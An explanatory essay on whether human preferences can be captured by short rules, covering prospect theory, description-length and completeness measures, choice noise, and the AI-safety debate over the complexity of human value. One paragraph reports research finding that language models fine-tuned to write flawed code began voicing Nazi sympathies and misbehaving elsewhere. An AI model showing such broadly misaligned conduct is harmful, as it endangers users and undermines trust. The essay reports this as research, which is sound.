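# How compressible are human preferences? Evidence from models that predict human decisions

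## What would it mean for human preferences to be compressible?

A person's preferences are compressible to the extent that a short rule reproduces what the person chooses. Economists and psychologists use "preference" to mean a ranking. Someone prefers tea to coffee if she would take the tea when she could have either. Researchers can't observe the ranking directly, so they observe choices and look for a short rule that could reproduce a long record of them.

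Most of the evidence comes from gambles. A gamble is an option with several possible payoffs, each with a known probability, such as a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Gambles suit the question because a few numbers describe each one completely. A choice problem is a choice between two or more options, usually two gambles or a gamble and a sure sum. The choice rate of an option is the share of people who take it. People who work on AI safety have argued since at least 2007 about a more ambitious question, whether everything that people value could fit into a short description. A good answer to either question can be a poor guide to the other.

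### Rules for choosing between gambles

The simplest rule compares expected values: multiply each payoff by its probability and add up. A 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of $10, so the rule picks a sure $12 over it. Expected utility theory keeps the sum but replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), a number for how much the payoff is worth to the person:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

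In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, the sum of each possible payoff's utility, u, multiplied by its probability. If u flattens as payoffs grow, the hundredth dollar adds less utility than the first, and the person avoids risk. For decades economists used expected utility both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of how real people choose.

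If utility is u(x) = x^0.88, a gently flattening curve, then u(100) is about 57.5, and a 10% chance of $100 has an expected utility of about 5.8. The sure $12 has a utility of about 8.9, so it is also the better choice under expected utility, and by a wider margin.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives the opposite answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put it into the form that most researchers now use, cumulative prospect theory. It departs from expected utility in two places. People value gains and losses from a reference point instead of their total wealth, and they multiply each value by a decision weight that differs from the probability:

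v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The weighting function w is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between, so it overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight on each is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). For losses, the weight on each is w(the chance of doing at least that badly) minus w(the chance of doing worse), with a separate exponent.

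To estimate the constants, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between 56 gambles and a series of sure sums, over three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ (0.69 in the version for losses). A λ of 2.25 means a loss counts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain. In a direct test, the students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could otherwise win about $202.

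With γ at 0.61, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19. The gamble is then worth about 10.7 and the sure $12 is still worth 8.9, so prospect theory predicts that a person will take the gamble. The utility curve is the same in both calculations, so the weight alone reverses the predicted choice.

The students' valuations show how much the formula contributes. The table compares the sure sum that the median student found as good as a chance of winning $100 with the sums that each rule implies.

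| Chance of $100 | Median student | Expected value | Expected utility (x^0.88) | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $5 | $3 | $10 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $21 | $25 |
| 50% | $36 | $50 | $45 | $37 |
| 75% | $52 | $75 | $72 | $53 |
| 95% | $78 | $95 | $94 | $77 |

Two constants are enough to match four of the sums to within two dollars, though they miss the long shot by four dollars. The constants come from these same students, so the match is not yet a prediction. Expected utility with a power curve would need different exponents to match different rows, about 1.5 for the first, 0.7 for the third and 0.2 for the last.

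A more elaborate curve might do better on the table, but no utility curve can explain the choices in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. 68% of the managers took the certain $25,000. The second problem was identical except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. In each problem, the two options pay the same in that case, so under expected utility it adds the same amount to both, whatever the shape of u, and can't affect the choice between them. Each manager should therefore choose the same way in both problems. Yet 77% took the bet on $75,000 in the second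 problem, and 53% of the managers switched to it from the safer option.

So a short formula can capture a regularity that expected utility misses. But it doesn't let us predict each of a person's answers. When the students valued some of the same gambles again in a later session, their valuations correlated with the earlier ones at only 0.55 on average.

### Counting the bits

A rule that is often right but sometimes wrong can still shorten the description of the data, and information theory lets us measure how many bits it saves. The description length of a dataset is the number of bits needed to state a model and then state the data using that model.

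Without a model, a record of 1,000 choices between two options takes 1,000 bits to store, because each choice has to be treated as a coin flip, which takes one bit. A model can shorten the record. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code uses −log₂P bits for an outcome to which the model gives probability P, so likely outcomes get short codes. If a model picks the right option 80% of the time and gives each pick a probability of 80%, each correct prediction takes 0.32 bits and each wrong one takes 2.32. The 800 correct predictions take about 258 bits and the 200 wrong ones about 464, for a total of 722.

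The saving depends on how well calibrated the model is, meaning how closely its probabilities match its success rate. A model that was also right 80% of the time but gave every pick a probability of 99% would need about 1,340 bits for the same record, which is more than it would need if it gave each option a probability of 50%.

Decoding the record also requires the model, so the model's length counts toward the total. The 80% model saves 278 bits, so it compresses the record only if it can be stated in fewer than 278 bits. Prospect theory's five constants take fewer than 40 bits at the precision given above. Its formulas take more, but they only have to be stated once, so they might use up much of the saving over 1,000 choices but would hardly matter over 100,000.

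The number of constants in a model can be a poor measure of its length. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) compared two theories with two constants each, one an expected utility theory with a power curve and the other a theory with a straight-line utility and bent probabilities. He simulated 10,000 records of 50 gambles from each theory and then checked which theory the standard selection criteria picked. When expected utility had generated the data, the criteria that penalize a model by its number of constants picked it 48% of the time, no better than chance. Both constants in the expected utility theory bend the same curve, while those in the second theory control the bend and height of its probability weighting function separately, so the second theory can fit far more patterns, including noise.

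Cueva measures a model's flexibility directly. For every record the experiment could have produced, the method finds the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives that record, then adds these probabilities up. The logarithm of the sum is the model's penalty, so a model that could have fitted nearly anything gets a large one. The penalty was about 7.4 bits for the model with bent probabilities and 2.7 for expected utility. With this penalty, the criterion picked the right theory 99% of the time, whichever of the two was true. When Cueva applied it to an existing set of real valuations of gambles, it favored lean probability-weighting models over fuller versions of prospect theory, which suggests that some of the theory's parts don't always improve the fit enough to justify the flexibility they add.

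He also found that a theory can beat chance without compressing the data. In a cooperation experiment, the best of the theories that only list the permitted choices did better than its breadth alone would explain, but coding the data with it took more bits than using no theory. Only the versions that assigned probabilities to the choices reduced the number of bits needed.

In Shannon's theory, the expected number of bits needed to code data with a model equals the entropy of the data, which no model can get below, plus extra bits for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Suppose the best possible model of those 1,000 choices would be right 85% of the time and so need about 610 bits. The 80% model needs 722, so 112 of its bits are due to structure it has missed, and the other 610 are noise.

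Asking how compressible preferences are therefore means asking how short the rule is, how much of the predictable variation it covers, and how much noise is left, which limits any model's score. In this example, the rule saves 278 of a possible 390 bits, or 71%, and economists call this kind of share completeness. The three answers can vary independently. A very short rule may capture almost everything predictable about very noisy choices and still have poor accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, we can't tell from that figure alone whether its errors come from noise or from psychology that nobody has described yet.

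### The dispute over the complexity of value

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. It measures description length without depending on a particular theory or code. Changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most strings have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. Anyone can prove that a string is simple by producing a short program that prints it, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists.

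Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) applies the idea to human values. It imagines a device that makes any specified outcome happen, and a user whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The user asks the device to get her as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Ruling out one bad outcome leaves others possible, because the user cares about her life, her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky allows that a finite message would describe all the judgments a person would make, but writes that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small."

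The fullest statement of the thesis is *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, such as life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, justice and adventure. People often try to reduce one item to another, for instance by saying that freedom matters because it makes people happy. The entry tests such a reduction by looking for another way to produce the happiness. A powerful machine designed only to maximize happiness would not need freedom, since it could fill the world with brains set to maximum pleasure. If the reductions fail, a description of human values has to list each item separately.

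The entry contrasts this with finding out what is true, where the same small core (prefer simple hypotheses, prefer those that fit the evidence) works for both finding fruit and discovering general relativity. The thesis is that goodness has no such core, so good behavior on familiar problems need not carry over to strange ones. The entry adds that value is fragile, in that a description with 950 of the 1,000 necessary bytes might secure none of the value rather than 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes were the ones requiring somebody to be conscious.

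The Arbital entry's weakest argument is that few strings are compressible, so we should expect every attempt at a simple summary of value to fail. This counting argument applies to strings picked at random, which human values were not. The positions of the planets would also have looked like a long list of separate facts before anyone had a theory of gravity. Frankena's list and the failed reductions are better evidence that value has no simple summary.

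In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. The model's answers were open to inspection, and it generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had long thought it would be hard to write down a function that picks out valuable outcomes. Barnett argued that such a function was now nearly available, since a programmer could query the model. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He thought the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn values from data instead of having someone write them in by hand, and that this is little evidence about how hard alignment is once machines learn so well.

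In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could understand or predict human values. His point was about the complexity of what one has to get a machine to pursue. The two men therefore agree on more than their heated exchange suggests. Arbital's statement of the thesis explicitly allows indirect solutions, such as a machine that learns values by observing people, and a language model trained on human writing is at least similar to that.

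### Short for whom?

Gunnar Zarncke (2026), in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, came at the question from the side of the learner. Suppose that a machine must infer a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, by watching how people behave. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had worked out a number of demonstrations that lets a learner perform nearly as well as the person it watches:

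m = 2k(h/ε)² ln(2k/q)

Here k is the number of features the reward depends on, h is how many steps ahead the person plans, ε is the tolerated error and q is the chance of failure. With a horizon of 100 steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, learning a reward with 1,000 features requires about 21 billion demonstrations, while 10 features require about 120 million. Zarncke concludes that values are learnable only if they pass through a narrow channel. He thinks evolution produced one by routing motivation through a few simple signals in the brain, and he interprets people's inconsistency as a sign of lossy compression.

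The arithmetic is right, but it does not support the conclusion. The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so a learner with fewer might still succeed. It also assumes that the learner already has the k features and only needs to find their weights. If one of the ten features is "a good human relationship", the formula counts it as a single feature even though it could contain almost all the complexity of value.

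Commenters on Zarncke's post debated a version of this, starting from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. Language models trained to write flawed code also began to express Nazi sympathies and misbehave in unrelated ways. Later work traced such shifts to one or a few directions in a model's internal activity. One commenter took this as a sign that a model's whole sense of morality occupies a very small space. Another replied that the direction points to something the model has already learned, rather than describing goodness. This commenter added that models probably have a single direction for "elephant" too, but sending an alien that one number wouldn't explain elephants to it. Zarncke accepted that each dimension may have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

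The length of a description depends on what information is already available. Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact by defining the complexity of x given y as the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has access to y. For example, a call number is a complete description of a book only if you have the library. Human values may likewise have a very short description given a trained language model, but a very long one given nothing.

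Existing models do set an upper limit on the length. The commenter who had raised the experiment noted that some decent models fit into about eight gigabytes and hold a great deal besides ethics, so a fair approximation of goodness must fit into less. That limit is still far more than a page of code. Barnett can argue that the length no longer matters in practice, because everyone now has access to such models. His opponents can answer that a machine's motives still have to come from somewhere, and that a pointer to a model's concept of goodness helps only if it still picks out the right thing in situations unlike any in the machine's training. If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, counts the flawed-code result as mildly good news about weak systems but expresses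 strong doubt that the direction inside the model represents actual goodness. One position in a forum exchange, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, is that neither humans nor language models have yet found what goodness is, and that human moral intuitions and moral systems both fail badly outside familiar experience. If that is right, a model that matches human judgment has matched something that is reliable only in familiar situations.

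The gambling data bear only indirectly on this dispute. Prospect theory is short when money, probabilities and arithmetic are taken as given, and the experimenter supplies all three by turning the options into numbers. Its value function relates $100 to $12 but leaves out what the money is for, which is where Frankena's list would begin. A formula that predicts choices also doesn't settle which of its parts are values. The weight of 0.19 on a 10% chance might reflect the pleasure of hoping or a mistake about odds, and the formula predicts the same choice either way.

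Someone's choices can be hard to compress even if their values are simple, and the reverse is also possible. A chess master's goal can be stated in one sentence, but her moves are very hard to predict. A driver who always fills up at the cheapest station follows a rule of a few words at the pump, whatever else he cares about. So a short rule for choices between gambles, even one that covered all the predictable variation, would not refute Yudkowsky's claim that human values are complex. A record of such choices that nobody could compress would not support his claim either, because what is left over might be only noise.

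## How is the structure that a model captures measured?

To tell whether a model's errors are noise, we need to know how well any model could have done with the same information, which raw accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a bank sends out four kinds of loan offer in equal numbers: with a low rate, a long term, both or neither. A simple model predicts that everybody accepts an offer with both features, half accept an offer with only one, and nobody accepts an offer with neither. In one town, this is what happens. In another, 90% accept an offer with only the low rate and 10% accept one with only the long term. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average squared gap between prediction and answer is 0.125 in both towns. A model that gave the two features different weights would cut the error to 0.045 in the second town, but no model that uses only these features could do better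 than 0.125 in the first.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use an abstract version of this example to argue for a score they call completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in prediction error that a model achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

The naive error comes from a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The best possible error is the lowest that any rule could achieve using the recorded features of each problem. If the naive error is 0.10, the model's error is 0.04 and the best possible error is 0.02, the model has removed 0.06 of the 0.08 that could be removed, so it is 75% complete. It would be 60% complete if the best possible error were zero. In the loan example, if the naive rule is to guess 50% for every offer, the model is 100% complete in the first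 town and 61% complete in the second. Cueva defines the same ratio for description lengths, with the entropy of the data as the best possible score.

### Estimating the best possible error

The naive error and the model's error are easy to compute. The best possible error is harder because nobody knows the best possible rule. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table that predicts, for each problem, the average answer people gave. For squared errors, no single prediction beats the true average, so a table of true averages would reach the best possible error. To avoid testing the table on the answers used to build it, they split the data into ten parts, build the table from nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They fit and test the models in the same way.

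The table needs many answers to each problem because an average of a few answers is itself partly noise. If the answers to a problem have variance σ², an average of n answers has an expected squared error of σ²/n as an estimate of the true average. The table's expected error on a new answer is therefore

σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

With one answer per row, the table's error is twice the lowest possible error. With ten answers per row it is 10% too high, and with 160 it is less than 1% too high. A table with too few answers overstates the lowest possible error, which makes every model look more complete than it is.

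The researchers' main dataset came from an experiment that Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper had run with 179 students in Zurich. Each student valued the same 50 gambles, half with gains and half with losses, and each gamble had two possible payoffs. The student compared each gamble with 20 evenly spaced sure amounts between its two payoffs. The answers gave the student's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student considered as good as the gamble. The experiment produced 8,906 valuations, and the task was to predict each one from the gamble's payoffs and probabilities.

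Predicting that everyone values a gamble at its expected value gave a mean squared error of 103.81, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 units of money. Cumulative prospect theory with four fitted constants had an error of 68.43, or a typical miss of about 8.3. The lookup table did only slightly better, with an error of 65.58, or a typical miss of 8.1. Prospect theory is therefore 92% complete, even though it reduced the typical miss by only about 2 units. No theory that uses only the payoffs and probabilities could do much better on these gambles.

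We can check whether 179 students were enough because the researchers also filled in the table from random samples of the data. With a tenth of the data, each row rests on about 16 answers, and the formula above predicts an error of about 69.2. The actual error was 69.47, which is higher than prospect theory's error on the full data. Anyone who took 69.47 as the lowest possible error would have concluded that the theory was more than 100% complete. With 70% of the data, the table's error fell to 65.68, and adding the remaining answers hardly changed it.

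An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), put prospect theory at 95% rather than 92%, and expected utility at 11%. The formula printed in that version left a gamble's worth in units of value, while the 2021 manuscript converts it back into money, which may explain the difference. By either estimate, prospect theory captures nearly all the structure in these valuations, while expected utility hardly improves on expected value. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2022.

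### A low score: imitating a coin

The same method gives a very different result for how people imitate randomness. Online workers made up strings of eight coin flips after being told they would be paid only if a program couldn't confidently identify their strings as human. Excluding people who kept repeating the same string left 21,975 strings from 471 people. The models' task was to predict the chance of heads on the eighth flip from the first seven.

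A constant guess of 50% has an error of 0.25. The best model tested, adapted from work by Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, had an error of 0.2492. It makes heads less likely after recent heads, since people expect streaks to end. A lookup table with a row for each of the 128 possible openings had an error of 0.2441. The model therefore removed 0.3% of the total error, which is 14% of the error that the table removed. The introduction to the 2019 version gives 24%, but the results in both that version and the 2021 manuscript work out to 14%. The 14% is a rough estimate, because the model's improvement of 0.0008 is barely larger than the standard error of its score.

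A low score could mean that behavior is complicated or that nobody has found the right simple rule. There is evidence here for the second explanation. The researchers built a much smaller table that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips. Its eight rows captured 59% of the predictable structure, about four times as much as a theory designed for the purpose. People seem to keep a rough tally and even it out. The other 41% depends on the order of the flips and may need a longer description.

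### How many people is a model worth?

In 2007 Ido Erev and colleagues had proposed another way to score a model, the equivalent number of observations. It is the number of people one would have to observe on a problem before their average predicted the next person as well as the model does. Since the average of n answers has an expected error of σ²(1 + 1/n), we can set this equal to the model's error E and solve for n:

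n = σ² / (E − σ²)

Here σ² is the lowest possible error. The table applies the formula to the earlier examples, using the lookup table's error as σ² for the two real datasets.

| Task | Naive error | Model's error | Best possible error | Completeness | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 75% | 1 |
| Valuing gambles (prospect theory) | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% | 23 |
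| Imitating a coin (Rabin and Vayanos) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% | 48 |

The lookup tables have some sampling error, and correcting for it would lower the last two figures to about 20 and 36.

Among models tested on the same data, those with more equivalent observations must also be more complete, because both scores rise as a model's error approaches the lowest possible error. Fudenberg and colleagues expected this relationship, but it fails across datasets. The coin model misses most of the structure, yet beating it takes more observations than beating prospect theory, because the eighth flip is so noisy that small samples are nearly useless. Even always guessing 50% is equivalent to about 41 observations. The equivalent number of observations therefore helps someone decide whether to trust a theory or run a small survey, but it can be high when a model captures very little of the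 structure.

Prospect theory also gives predictions for gambles that nobody has tried, an advantage that neither score measures. A survey of 23 people about one gamble gives an estimate only for that gamble.

### Could the model have fitted anything?

A lookup table is as complete as the data allow, but it contains no theory. It stores 50 averages for 50 gambles and cannot predict how people would value a 51st. A flexible formula can have a milder version of the same problem. It may score well because it can fit almost any set of valuations, including ones that no human would give.

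To measure this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, fit models to invented data. They generate random valuations of the 25 Zurich gambles with gains, subject to two conditions. Each valuation has to lie between the gamble's two payoffs, and a gamble that is plainly better than another has to get a higher valuation. They then fit the model to each invented dataset and compute its restrictiveness:

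restrictiveness = model's average error on invented data / baseline's average error on invented data

Restrictiveness is 0 for a model that can match any data and 1 for one that fits invented data no better than the baseline, which here is expected value. A version of prospect theory with three constants was 95% complete on the real valuations, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28. It would have fitted most sensible-looking data well, so its high completeness is weaker evidence than it seems. In disappointment aversion, another theory, people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of the gamble's worth to them. It was more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27% complete, so it rules out much of what people do.

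Prospect theory's restrictiveness is low partly because the gambles have only two payoffs, which leaves few ways for valuations to be strange once the two conditions hold. The theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 on 18 gambles with three payoffs and 0.83 on ten gambles with six payoffs, so a good fit to these gambles would be much more impressive.

In prospect theory, the constant that bends the probability weighting curve adds a lot of completeness and reduces restrictiveness only slightly, while the constant that raises or lowers the whole curve adds little completeness and reduces restrictiveness a lot. A model with only the bending constant was both more complete and more restrictive than a model with two constants, one for the weighting curve's height and one for the utility curve. This suggests that the bending constant accounts for much of prospect theory's accuracy on these gambles.

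### Paying for flexibility in bits

Completeness and restrictiveness often disagree about which model is better, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave the trade-off to the reader's judgment. Description length settles it by putting fit and flexibility in the same units. The length of the data under a model is

L = −log P(data) + C

where P(data) is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and C is Cueva's penalty for flexibility.

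The theory with bent probabilities in Cueva's simulation was Menahem Yaari's 1987 dual theory. The 50 simulated gambles combined five probabilities, from 10% to 90%, with ten pairs of payoffs. Each valuation included random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the gap between the payoffs. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which count constants, gave both theories the same penalty and so favored whichever fitted better. They picked dual theory more than 99% of the time when it was true, so nearly all of their mistakes were in picking it when the other theory was true.

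Cueva's other figures use natural logarithms. In those units, the penalties of 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for dual theory are 1.88 and 5.12. The difference of 3.24 means that dual theory can produce roughly 25 times as many distinguishable patterns of answers as expected utility can.

More surprisingly, testing on held-out data didn't solve the problem. Cross-validation, which scores theories only on prediction, recovered expected utility in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the criteria that count constants and 99% for description length. The two constants in expected utility have nearly the same effect, so their estimates vary widely from one training sample to the next, which makes the theory's predictions worse even though it is true. A false theory with more stable estimates can then predict better. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking theories by prediction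 alone on a small dataset.

The penalty also depends on the experiment. Cueva repeated the comparison with one constant per theory. When the payoffs covered a wide range, the penalties were similar, at 2.50 for expected utility and 2.18 for dual theory. When all the payoffs were close together, bending the utility curve hardly changed any prediction, and the penalty for expected utility fell to 0.19. In that case, when expected utility was the true theory, cross-validation identified it only 56% of the time, compared with 99% for description length. When all the probabilities were close to 37%, the penalty for dual theory fell instead, to 0.04. Researchers can compute these penalties before collecting data, to check whether an experiment will favor one theory.

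Cueva then fitted models to each student's valuations separately, using the same Zurich data as Fudenberg and colleagues. The table shows how many of the 179 students each criterion assigned to each kind of model.

| Criterion | One weighting constant | Two weighting constants | Full prospect theory | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 86 | 56 | 15 | 22 |
| Bayesian criterion | 49 | 70 | 44 | 16 |
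| Akaike criterion | 29 | 53 | 76 | 21 |
| Cross-validation | 26 | 43 | 78 | 32 |

By description length, about four-fifths of the students need only a weighting curve and a straight line for the value of money. The full theory has four constants here, and its penalty is 11.5 units higher than that of the one-constant model, which is hard to make up with 50 answers. This is compatible with the full theory's 92% completeness, because the gain in fit from a useful constant grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. The full theory could therefore be justified for thousands of pooled answers but not for each student.

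The exact counts depend on the range of values allowed for each constant, because that range affects the penalty. The penalty becomes infinite if the noise can be arbitrarily small. Cueva set a reasonable minimum for the noise, based on the spacing of the 20 sure amounts, but a different minimum would change the penalties. The importance of the weighting curve is more certain, because under each of the four criteria, the model selected for at least 158 of the students includes one.

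### Predicting before fitting

The scores so far come from theories whose constants were fitted to answers in the same experiment. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, asks how much of the score is left without that fitting. Researchers who use prospect theory usually have some idea of its constants from earlier studies. Einsiedler therefore draws the constants at random from a distribution based on a recent meta-analysis, makes predictions for the 25 Zurich gambles with gains, and averages the errors over 1,000 draws.

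Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility 85%, and disappointment aversion 3%. So about two-thirds of prospect theory's success on these gambles was available before anyone saw the students' answers. That figure is probably too low, because it is the score of a typical draw. With squared errors, averaging the predictions from all the draws would do at least as well.

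Einsiedler's results also weaken the complaint that prospect theory can fit anything. Its formula allows a wide range of behavior, but most of that range requires constants that are unlikely given earlier studies. When the constants were weighted by their distribution in the literature, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. If the constants carry over from earlier studies, compression also improves, because stating them for each new dataset takes fewer bits. However, the literature's values suited losses less well than gains, so this improvement probably varies across datasets.

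### What the score depends on

The baseline matters because completeness measures only the improvement over it. In the made-up example, a worse naive rule with an error of 0.20 would raise the same model's completeness from 75% to 89%. The Zurich result is fairly safe from this problem because its baseline, expected value, is already a sensible rule, and prospect theory would still be about 95% complete on the 2019 figures if expected utility were the baseline instead.

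The choice of problems can matter more. Every Zurich gamble has two possible payoffs, and Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments by Bernheim and Sprenger as evidence that prospect theory won't be nearly complete for all gambles with three. One model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% on another. Few datasets outside the laboratory have enough answers to each problem for a lookup table. Without one, researchers have to use a machine learning model to approximate the best possible rule. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists bargaining outcomes, choice under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages among the things such models now predict better than classic economic models do. But a better algorithm might lower the error further, so a completeness score based on a machine learning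 model is an upper limit on the true score.

What counts as noise depends on which features are recorded. With only one average per gamble, every difference between students counts as unpredictable. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles and predicted the other 45 separately for each group. The lowest possible error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. Prospect theory, with separate constants for each group, had an error of 57.14 and was 96% complete. The test used fewer students and gambles, so the comparison is approximate, but around 15% of the error that had seemed irreducible was predictable from five answers. Some of the remaining error may come from further differences between people, and some from people who would answer differently if asked again. Researchers can separate the two only by asking the same person the same question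 more than once.

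## How much of human choice is noise that no model can predict?

People who face the same choice problem twice often choose differently the second time. The share of repeated problems on which they switch, called the reversal rate, is the most direct evidence of noise in choice.

In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered Harvard students and National Guardsmen the same bets in a dice game, with a range of prizes. A player's acceptance rate climbed gradually as the prize rose, rather than jumping from never to always at a fixed cutoff. In the middle of the range, a player would take a bet on one occasion and refuse the same bet on another.

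Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave business students 12 choices between gambles, then repeated one of them. Of 348 students, 31.6% switched on the repeat, and playing for real money made no difference. In two-thirds of the pairs the two gambles had the same expected value, so many students may have had little reason to prefer either. Only 4 of 30 students switched when the repeat came straight after the original, compared with about 35% when more than three other problems came in between. People who remember their first answer may give it again, so the switching rate after a short delay can understate how noisy their choices are.

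Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published a similar experiment in the same year and found a reversal rate of 26.5%. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had people answer 100 choice problems on two occasions. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six common assumptions about choice errors and found support for only two. The assumptions that failed included those that let researchers pool different people's answers. In all four studies, between a quarter and a third of people changed their answer when a question was repeated.

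People did not choose more consistently when problems were repeated in the same order rather than a different one, according to *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024). The paper tested whether people switch answers because the context has changed, since earlier choices can influence later ones and most experimenters shuffle problems before repeating them. In the first experiment, 155 people answered 47 problems four times each, and any two of a person's answers to the same problem matched 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people answered 72 problems 12 times each over three days, and the match rate was 76.0%.

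### From reversals to a ceiling

Suppose that a person takes one option with probability p each time she sees a problem, and that her answers are independent. She switches if she picks either option first and the other one second, so her reversal rate is

r = 2p(1 − p)

A model can do no better than always predict the option she takes more often. Solving for the probability of that option gives the model's highest possible accuracy:

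a = (1 + √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If every problem is equally noisy, a reversal rate of 25% puts the ceiling at about 85%. If she instead always gives the same answer to half the problems and flips a fair coin on the others, she still reverses 25% of the time, but the ceiling is only 75%. All other mixtures fall in between, so a reversal rate of r puts the ceiling between 1 − r and a.

| Experiment | Reversal rate | Ceiling on accuracy |
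|---|---|---|
| Camerer | 31.6% | 68–80% |
| Starmer and Sugden, 1989 | 26.5% | 74–84% |
| Hey, 2001 (successive rounds only) | 10.2% | 90–95% |
| Glöckner and Pachur, 2012 | 21% | 79–88% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | 19.3% | 81–89% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | 24.0% | 76–86% |

Choices can be more compressible even when the ceiling on accuracy is lower. If every problem splits about 85/15, the best possible accuracy is about 85%, and recording 1,000 choices takes about 601 bits even with a perfect model. If half the answers are certain and half are coin flips, the ceiling falls to 75%, but recording 1,000 choices takes only 500 bits because the certain answers need none. The lowest possible mean squared error is 0.125 in both cases. For a problem where people choose one option with probability p, the lowest squared error is p(1 − p), which is half the reversal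 rate. The reversal rate therefore determines the lowest squared error exactly but gives only a range for the best accuracy.

These ceilings apply to a model that is given each person's own choice probabilities. A model given only the problem has a lower ceiling, because people's preferences differ. Choice rates are much easier to predict than individual choices. If 100 people each flip a coin to decide whether to take a gamble, the share who take it will usually be within ten points of 50%, so a model can predict the rate well and still get about half of the individual choices wrong.

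The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between the first answer and the second. Spicer and colleagues found that people became more consistent as the experiment went on, and that answers further apart in time matched less often. With practice, people in the first experiment moved away from expected value and relied more on the simple rule of taking the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst payoff. The share of choices that fit this rule rose by about two percentage points per round. So some of the reversals came from a trend that a model could predict.

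### Where the noise comes from

The simplest explanation for noise in human choices is that people slip. A person knows what she wants but, with some fixed probability, presses the wrong key or stops paying attention. If slips were the only source of noise, she would make as many mistakes on easy problems as on hard ones.

Noise might also enter when she compares the two options. In the version that Orme and Hey used, she takes the first option if V(A) − V(B) + ε is positive, where V is the value of an option and ε is a random error. The drift diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, adds a time course:

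X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

X is the evidence gathered so far, u is the value of an option, and α controls how fast the evidence builds up. The person chooses A when X reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one. When the values are close, the evidence builds up slowly, so she takes longer and makes mistakes more often.

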